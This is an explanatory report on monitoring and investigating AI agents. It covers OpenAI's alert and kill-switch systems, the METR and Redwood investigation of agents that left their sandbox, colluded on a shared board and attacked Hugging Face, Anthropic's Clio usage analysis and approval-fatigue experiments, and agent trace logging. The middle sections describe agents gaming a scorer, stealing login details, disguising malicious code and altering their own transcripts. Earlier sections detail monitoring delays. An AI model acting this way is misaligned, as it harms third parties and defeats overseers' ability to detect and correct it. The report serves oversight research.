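NDTV Profit reports that high-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. This applies only where the company has switched on paging, which interrupts whoever is on duty. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for all types of work. OpenAI sends pages at any hour only for the training of its most advanced models. Pages about other work go out during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where paging is switched off.

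The monitor still examines every run of the coding agents it originally covered, but an urgent alert does not interrupt anyone. This may be a sensible choice, because people who receive hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss real ones, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did. The choice also means that full automated coverage gives little indication of how quickly a person would step in.

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face attack with its new monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the real breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene. But the attack began in an evaluation, and because staff respond to alerts about evaluations only during working hours, an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday might wait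 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

The replay was also OpenAI's own reconstruction of an incident that its engineers had already studied. An incident in September is stronger evidence because it was new. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune. Anthropic took between several weeks and seven months to discover the incidents in its own evaluations.

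OpenAI also uses a version of the monitor for some customers of its most capable models, but does not routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where possible, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user what happened. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, which have to decide how many false alarms they can handle.

### Checking an agent while it is still working

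A review that starts after a run has ended is too late to stop anything the agent did. OpenAI now does some of its checks during the run instead. For Codex and advanced training, the second layer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI also plans to check at least every 30 minutes.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor stops a job, Control Room refuses all the job's further requests and the model produces no more output. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access to the models. OpenAI put the check in the software that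 runs the model because research code changes constantly and differs from team to team, which makes it a poor place for a safeguard.

The model stops within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction, so most of the delay comes earlier. An agent could continue for 45 minutes before a person starts to read, because checks run every 30 minutes and an alert takes another 15 minutes to reach someone. At the average rate estimated earlier for Anthropic's agents, about one decision every 80 seconds, it would make about 34 decisions in that time. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically, without waiting for a person.

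The delay has one advantage in training. A model that receives a lower reward whenever its chain of thought reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping, an effect OpenAI has observed. When a training run triggers an alert, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the run in the training data. The monitor works in parallel, so training does not have to wait for each investigation to finish.

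Checking every action before it happens would prevent more harm, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that faster monitoring could eventually make this possible at OpenAI. But false alarms would then interrupt the agents as well as the reviewers. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless actions and these errors are independent. In a harmless run of 200 actions, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. A monitor that blocks actions therefore needs a far lower false positive rate than one that reviews finished runs, or it has to look for fewer things, as Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations does.

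## The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations in which the attack on Hugging Face began, so investigators had to work from stored records.

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security test in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. On July 11, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. They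 reached private databases and code before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The commentator thezvi dates OpenAI's discovery to between July 18 and 20 in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*. He argues that OpenAI "just didn't look", and that the model had not worked hard to cover its tracks from the company.

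### What the investigators had to read

OpenAI then invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

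OpenAI did not let the investigators publish exact lengths, but most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Assuming an average of 3 million, the collection held 3.9 billion tokens. At the reading rate used earlier, about 19,000 tokens an hour, the three investigators would each have needed more than 30 working years, even with the transcripts divided among them.

The investigators used AI agents instead, nearly all of them based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the last visit, OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to read the whole collection, at its assumed size, in ten minutes. They used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The total is ten times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on all their benchmark runs.

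### How people and AI agents divided the work

The message board contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments. The agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to get around a limit on entry length. The table gives the counts for the week of the incident.

| Type of entry | Number, July 7–13 |
|---|---|
| Pieces of files | 972,978 (from 5,161 files) |
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
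| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as claiming or halting work | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Not classified | 75,169 |

The investigators could sort the entries into these types with simple text patterns because the agents had developed their own conventions, often opening a message with a word such as "ask", "result" or "hold". The investigators used AI agents to write most of the patterns. They checked samples of what the patterns had matched and missed, but did not have time to inspect each pattern in detail.

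The patterns could identify a question but not what it was about. The messages were so compressed that they made little sense to anyone who didn't know what the sender had been doing. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore went through the transcripts one context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) at a time. In each window it picked out and summarised the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages by project.

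This second collection contained about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, far more than the board did. Wijk and colleagues think it includes some messages twice, as well as many that agents tried and failed to post. They used it to show how the agents' attention shifted over time, and took the total message count from the board.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for each of twelve behaviours, such as taking part in the attack, helping other agents or considering whether to warn humans. The model explained each passage it selected and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, followed up some of them in the transcripts and wrote reports. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack comes from one of these searches, so it depends on a model's judgement of what counted as taking part.

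The three investigators read many of the messages, along with transcript passages that the AI agents had selected and a few chosen at random. They tried to check the most important claims by hand, but even the analysis was too long to check fully this way, at well over a thousand pages. Each investigator would have needed about 12 hours to read a third of it once, assuming 500 words a page. They did not have time to read much of the final analysis for three of the twelve searches.

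### Mistakes the AI analysts made

Some of the mistakes were omissions. An AI agent preparing an early chart left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. In a test on the second visit, an AI agent searched for the transcripts where 15 messages about the attack had originated. It found three. A closer search by OpenAI later found six, so the agent had missed at least half of the transcripts it could have found.

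Other mistakes were inventions or false alarms. One AI agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were genuine. Another AI agent, asked to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up, though it also found real examples of conflict between agents.

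GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one run, an agent used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face, with a description that made the code look harmless. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the action.

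Anthropic's monitor had a similar weakness, but this weakness is more serious in an investigation because the AI analysts also chose which passages people read. A person who reads ten passages carefully can correct the summaries of those ten, but will not discover that the analyst left out a more damaging one.

Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught one. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model, and reading about cooperation among agents might have made it more inclined to protect them. A model from another company might have been less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's sympathies and blind spots, although companies train their models on much of the same text.

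Even an accurate and honest analyst has a further limitation. Sloan argues that a model asked to read documents and answer questions returns answers, whereas a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. In the investigation, for example, early searches for deception did not reveal that agents had altered their own transcripts. The investigators came across this on the last visit while following up one of those searches, and only then searched for tampering.

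Better prompts reduced some of the errors. Wijk and colleagues still believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them. But they say AI help made the work much faster, and that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without it.

### Why the whole was harder to understand than its parts

The attack on Hugging Face is recorded across many agents' transcripts. On July 9, an agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the others whether anyone had access. The next day, a second agent found working login details and shared them. Early on July 11, the second agent discovered a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, a third confirmed it, and hundreds more joined in. A fourth gained deeper access that afternoon and became one of the coordinators. Someone reading only the second agent's transcript could see that it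 had stolen login details, but would need the other transcripts to learn who had asked for access and what happened next.

OpenAI had not intended these agents to communicate, so no log linked each message to the run that had produced it. The investigators reconstructed these links by matching the text of messages to passages in the transcripts. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

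Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards on X that a single AI analyst could take in only a tiny fraction of the data. A context window of a million tokens would hold about 1/3,900 of the collection assumed above. The analyst could delegate the rest to sub-agents and read their reports, but Greenblatt suspects that AI agents have trouble getting useful analysis from sub-agents. A sub-agent may leave out a detail that looks trivial in one transcript, such as an unfamiliar name, so the analyst can't connect it with the same name elsewhere.

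The investigators made a mistake of this kind themselves when they took the word "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was part of a name, usually the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received a task that could be traced to that agent.

How much they understood depended heavily on which transcripts they had.

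| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity they contained | State of the investigators' knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 280 | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30% | Agents' reasoning about ethics and the types of message, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Just over 90% | The main projects, the leading coordinator and the altered transcripts |

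OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The search was a sensible way to find the attackers, but it probably made the break-in look like the agents' main activity, although it had grown out of a larger effort to fool the scorer. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript from the relevant test that mentioned the message board.

The investigators then checked their collection for gaps by having an AI agent search for the transcripts behind 100 randomly chosen messages from the board. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages, a likely author for six more, and neither for one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages. The sample supports this only narrowly, because one failure in 100 is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to about 4.7 per cent of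 all messages having an author outside the collection.

The fuller data changed the accepted explanation of the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Platformer corrected its earlier report that the agents wanted the answers to the test, which they could already produce. AI analysts examined the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, so the order of the two motives is more certain than the percentages.

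### When agents alter their own transcripts

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, the agent had changed parts of the record so that they no longer matched what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

The true number is probably somewhat higher. The search that found the 96 cases missed others, including one by the agent that had started the message board. More skilful tampering would also be harder to find. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents got much further than the crude tests, because they would have expected to see some cases between those and a perfect forgery. They found no sign that agents had managed to change earlier parts of their transcripts by July 13, although many had tried.

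These changes probably had little effect on the account of this incident, but they show that some parts of a transcript are more reliable than others. Tool outputs come from the computer on which the agent is working, so an agent that gains enough control of that computer can influence the outputs recorded in the transcript. The agents did not appear to have falsified their chains of thought, in which they often stated plainly that the attack was outside the task.

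The agents' preparations for changing the record were visible in their transcripts, so someone who reads a transcript from the beginning may notice where its entries stop being trustworthy. Scanners of long transcripts often receive only a later section and may miss the changes as a result.

Independent records are the best protection against altered or incomplete logs. Some agents edited log files in their own sandboxes, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so the edits did not affect what the investigators received. The message board could also fill gaps in the transcripts. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent whose sandbox had been reset, which erased its memory of sending them and that part of its transcript. When the agent later saw the messages, it reasoned that it did not remember sending them. Hugging Face's records provided another check, and its account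 of when it cut the agents off agreed with the transcripts.

Some of these records survived partly by luck. On July 6, after heavy use by earlier agents had caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the software store and erased the messages agents had left there. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI copied the later message board on July 20. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it and could probably have deleted or changed messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents did so but could not rule it out.

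An organisation can reduce this risk by copying records promptly to a place its agents cannot reach, and by making a copy before it repairs an affected system. In the invented sales-report run, the database could keep its own log of which account wrote the 18,422 rows. A reviewer could then compare that log with the agent's transcript, so an agent trying to hide its actions would have to alter both.

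### The terms of access

METR published a proposal for such investigations in late July, before this one began. The table compares the proposal's main requests, as The Decoder reports them, with what the investigators received.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Permission to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
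| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI set the period to be investigated and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the investigation as covering only a small part of the episode. According to Platformer, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between July 13 and 19, just outside the investigated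 period.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. Critics argued that an investigation could not be independent if the company under investigation controlled the questions, the text and whether the investigators would be invited back.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this pressure, writing that they did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions, say that OpenAI removed nothing important except where the report notes it, and point out that they took no payment apart from the credits. They praise OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts and call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

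The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that its power to edit the text did limited damage. Its control over the data and the schedule mattered more. On August 3, the investigators asked for a broader set of transcripts but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because collecting the rest would take too long, but later supplied a fuller set. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, the report would have omitted both the altered transcripts and the main account of how the agents had organised themselves.

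### Whether AI help is keeping up

Greenblatt concludes that the difficulty of understanding such incidents appears to be growing faster than the help more capable AI provides. The AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they studied, but their work was still unreliable. He semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", a word for careless AI-generated text.

He also expects future investigators to lose several advantages he had. The agents wrote their reasoning in ordinary language, but future models may do much of it internally, where nobody can read it. The agents were not generally much more capable than people. The investigators had no strong reason to think their AI analysts would sabotage the work. Future incidents may also involve far more activity, such as teams of agents that run whole companies.

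Tools for finding known kinds of error are improving, however, partly because of better methods rather than better models, as the tests on TRAIL showed. The Hugging Face investigation also improved greatly within three weeks, with the same people and main model. Much of that improvement came from fuller data, so the early confusion was partly due to limited access to data. A company that kept complete, timestamped and linked records could avoid some of the reconstruction that took up the investigators' time.

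Detecting an attack is also easier than explaining it. One agent reacted to the message board with the words "We've found other agents!", and a monitor that read this could have raised an alarm without knowing about the larger plan. When OpenAI replayed the incident, its new monitors raised the alarm early. A company that stops such an incident early has far fewer logs to read afterwards.

Greenblatt's conclusion is therefore more convincing for investigations than for alarms. Even for investigations, it rests on one team's experience with one very complicated case, and nobody appears to have measured how fast investigations are getting harder or how fast AI help is improving. Researchers could test the conclusion by giving newer AI analysts the raw records of this attack, without the published report, and counting how many of the known events they find and how many they invent.

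## Studying agent use in aggregate: Anthropic's usage data

The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation came from OpenAI's own tests, so the company could let outsiders read them. Customer transcripts are harder to share because they may contain medical details, passwords or plans for unreleased products. Anthropic therefore studies its customers' sessions in aggregate. A language model reads each session, and researchers see only descriptions of large groups of sessions.

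### Why staff may not open customers' transcripts

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced the system Anthropic built to study usage in aggregate. They explain that people share sensitive personal and business information with AI assistants, and that reviewers would find the work repetitive and sometimes distressing. Users were also already sending millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read.

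Anthropic has also promised its customers privacy, telling them that employees who use Clio to study general usage have no access to raw conversations. A small number of employees may open conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing the company's usage rules or checking its safety systems. Clio's analyses leave out some organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data, and the usage figures published in 2024 excluded all business customers.

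A company can use software to examine a million customer transcripts without its researchers reading any of them. Hiring more reviewers would not change this, because most of them would not be allowed to open the files.

### How Clio works

Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", processes a sample of conversations in five steps.

1. **Extract features.** A small language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. It writes at most two sentences and has instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Ordinary programs compute simpler features, such as the number of messages.
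2. **Group similar conversations.** Another model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places *k* centre points among them, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries and repeats.
3. **Describe each group.** A larger language model receives 50 random summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It writes a short title and a two-sentence description of what sets the group apart.
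4. **Remove private details.** Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few user accounts. A model then checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.
5. **Build a hierarchy.** A model combines the groups, often thousands of them, into broader ones, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down.

Each level of Clio's hierarchy loses detail. In one example from a public dataset, a user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. Clio placed the conversation in a group about technical guidance on language models. The top-level group was titled "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

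Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the method costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. Agent transcripts can be much longer. If 100,000 transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens each, having a model read them would cost about $2,500 at the same prices. A person would need more than 500,000 hours.

### How Anthropic tested the results

Tamkin and colleagues first checked each step separately. People compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. They also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that, in an average group, about 3 per cent of the conversations did not clearly belong.

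To test the whole process, the team had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful or unethical subjects, it got 84 per cent right. The team attributes part of the difference to Claude's reluctance to write such conversations, which made the test data worse.

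Each topic in the first set had almost 1,000 conversations, so the test shows that Clio can measure how common a frequent topic is, but it gives little evidence about whether Clio would find something that happened twice.

In the hand check, the summaries most often failed on long conversations with several topics, where they left out some of the user's requests. This weakness matters more for agents, because their transcripts can be far longer and a two-sentence summary has room for little more than the task and its outcome. For the invented sales-report run, "The user asked the agent to repair an empty sales report" would be accurate, but it omits the borrowed admin account.

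The team also measured how much private information survived each step. An automated checker found some in about 10 per cent of 5,000 raw conversations, in about 1.5 per cent of the summaries and in none of the group descriptions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of the system with artificial conversations. Based on the results, they dispute that layers of filters protect users well enough without a formal mathematical guarantee.

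### Problems that only a group reveals

Some misuse is easier to see across many conversations than in a single transcript. Using Clio, Anthropic found many accounts being used to ask Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so a person reading any one of them would have found nothing wrong. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and banned them.

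For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. Anthropic had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. Knowing which harmless subjects cause false alarms could help a company reduce them without reading every alert. Claude's ratings are an imperfect standard, but they correlated well with people's ratings of 200 conversations the team had also used to check the summaries.

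### What a minimum group size hides

Suppose customers run 10 million agent sessions in a month. An analyst studies a random million of them, and the system hides any group with fewer than 100 sessions. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Problem | Sessions affected, of 10 million | Expected number in the sample | Large enough to appear as a group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a customer's backups | 2 | 0.2 | No |
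| Agent emails the wrong customers | 500 | 50 | No |
| Agent leaves temporary files behind | 20,000 | 2,000 | Yes |

The analyst learns about the untidy files but not the deleted backups. Studying all 10 million sessions would bring the misdirected emails above the minimum but leave the deleted backups far below it.

The two sessions with deleted backups might also end up in a larger group. Suppose that both are in the sample and Clio puts them among 4,000 sessions about database maintenance. The model that describes the group sees only 50 summaries, so the chance that it sees at least one of the two is

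1 − (3,950 / 4,000) × (3,949 / 3,999) ≈ 2.5 per cent.

Even then, the deletion would appear in the description only if the summary had mentioned it and the model had selected it for an account of what 4,000 sessions have in common.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Lowering the minimum would help only partly, because the method still relies on similarities between sessions. A monitor like OpenAI's, which assesses each run separately, is better for finding rare events, provided somebody is allowed to open the runs it flags.

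An analyst can sometimes work out a small count despite the minimum. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium, so the remaining conversation must be "high". An analyst could learn in the same way that one session in a group involved deleted data, but not which session it was or what had happened.

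### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and applied it to agents. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. In 2026, the company let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies. Anthropic reports that each group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations or coding sessions without seeing any of them.

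These projects showed that the results depend heavily on how a question is worded. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each, however small, and the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. Anthropic recommends adding an answer such as "nothing notable". It withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groupings.

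Such errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations behind a result. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on the Claude data.

Anthropic also asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published results. In two weeks they identified no one, but they linked one group of sessions to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will protect users better but also hide more uncommon events.

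### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic used the same approach for its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that outside customers had built on Claude. They could analyse what came before each call, but they could not connect the calls into complete runs. They also studied Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions, but these were mostly programming work.

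The study measured Claude Code's work in turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns are short enough for a user to watch. The rise to more than 45 minutes described earlier was in the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, and it fell somewhat after mid-January.

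Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience.

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let Claude act without asking for approval | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt Claude while it works | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

Anthropic's interpretation is that new users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. A turn without approval prompts may also contain more actions, so interruptions per turn could rise even if interruptions per action fall.

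Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent).

In agents built by customers, 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent for complex tasks. People may therefore be least involved in the runs that are hardest to reconstruct later. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

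The researchers classified 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in the sample, or about 8,000, as irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. They could not tell which of these calls were mistakes, and because some of the traffic came from tests, they could not tell whether all of the calls had real effects. They also excluded any group with too few customers or distinct tool calls, and privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

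### Whether approving each action can replace reading the log

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Approval is better than a later review in that it can prevent harm and the person who gives it usually knows the task. In the sales-report run, an employee who was asked to approve a command under the admin account might know immediately that the agent should not use that account.

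But people often stop reading permission prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users approve 97 per cent of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.99 per cent.

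Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which fits the earlier research on people searching for rare targets. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user.

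Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a classifier that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the classifier had let through, so using both checks would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic was testing its own product, and did not report in its article how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment.

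Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August. Many users had already stopped approving commands one by one, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

Having people approve each action would also be impractical for a large fleet. At the rate estimated earlier, Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents make about 375 decisions a second. If a person took five seconds to approve each one, Anthropic would need 1,875 people approving actions at all times.

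In the autonomy study, Anthropic argued that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. It thinks rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells these agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the later experiment supports its doubts about approval. The evidence that experienced users monitor agents well is weaker, because Anthropic counted their interruptions but did not measure how many problems they missed.

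Approval is therefore a poor substitute for reading the log afterwards. A person who approves commands one at a time may miss a problem that becomes clear only when she reads several together. She also approves each command before seeing its result. The log may record her approval, but a later reviewer cannot assume that she read or understood the command. The automatic classifier also let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and in real use a company might learn of such a command only from the log or the damage it caused.

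People may review more carefully when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect a preference for a different design rather than a safety concern. Approved plans also help later reviewers, who can compare what the user agreed to with what the agent did.

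## What companies that deploy agents record, keep and must review

A reviewer can compare an approved plan with what the agent did only if somebody stored both. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own models and write much of the software around them, so they can largely decide what to keep. Most other companies buy the model from one supplier and the monitoring software from another. Wang and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which 74 per cent of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21 per cent had a mature system for governing them.

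*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents onboard new clients by verifying identities, fetching credit histories and flagging possible compliance problems. Suppose an applicant named Anna Keller was born in 1984, but the agent enters 1948 when it asks a credit agency for her history. It receives the record of a different Anna Keller, who has two unpaid loans, and recommends that the bank refuse the applicant an overdraft. Keller and the bank's figures below are imaginary.

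### What the software records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. It calls each timed record in a trace a span, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out which details a span should contain. Monitoring software should normally record the tool's name, the model and the number of tokens. It records the text of the model's inputs and outputs only if the company switches that option on.

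| Part of Keller's run | Content | In the trace by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | credit_history | Yes |
| Time and duration | 10:42:07; 0.8 seconds | Yes |
| Error | None | Only if the call fails |
| Instructions to the model | "Check the date of birth against the passport" | No |
| Details sent to the tool | "Anna Keller, born 1948" | No |
| Result from the tool | "Two unpaid loans" | No |
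| The model's answer | "Recommend refusal" | No |

With the default settings, the bank would see a fast and successful call to the right tool, but would have no record of the wrong birth year, the other woman's loans or the recommendation.

OpenTelemetry leaves the text out because it is often sensitive and large. Storing it with the other monitoring data can be expensive, may break privacy rules, and could let engineers who only need response times see customers' finances. The project suggests recording the text directly in the trace mainly for systems still in testing. For systems in use, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting a reference to it in the trace. Companies that switch on recording may still lose some of the text, because the software can shorten long messages and some monitoring products limit the size of a record.

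Recorded inputs and outputs can reveal errors that a list of tool calls would miss. In *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call*, published by Sentry, which sells monitoring software, a developer describes building an assistant for visitors to an AI conference. When he asked it for famous speakers, it named Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, and when he questioned this, it answered that Altman's name came from the official conference data. The trace confirmed that the assistant had called a tool for conference data, which made the answer look well founded. But the developer had also recorded inputs and outputs, so he could see that the tool's reply contained no speakers. He then wrote an automatic test for invented names, which he says he would not have thought of before reading the trace.

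The format is also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI rules to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not published an official release by August 21. A company that relies on the defaults should therefore check them again after an update.

### Records that other companies hold

The bank may be unable to record some of the text. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning models in 2024, it withheld the raw chain of thought from customers, and several providers have since offered summaries instead. Without the original reasoning, the bank may not learn whether the agent misread Keller's passport or read it correctly and then mistyped the year. A missing chain of thought can also weaken automated monitoring, as happened in one of Anthropic's incidents.

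Other companies may hold other parts of the record. The model's provider has its own logs, an outside firm may have checked the passport, and the credit agency knows which birth year it received. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that such data is spread across organisations that do not share it. OpenTelemetry has a field for a conversation number, which can link the records of one conversation, but only if each supplier receives and stores the number. In Keller's case, the agency's record might be the most useful, since it would show the request for someone born in 1948 even if the bank had recorded no text.

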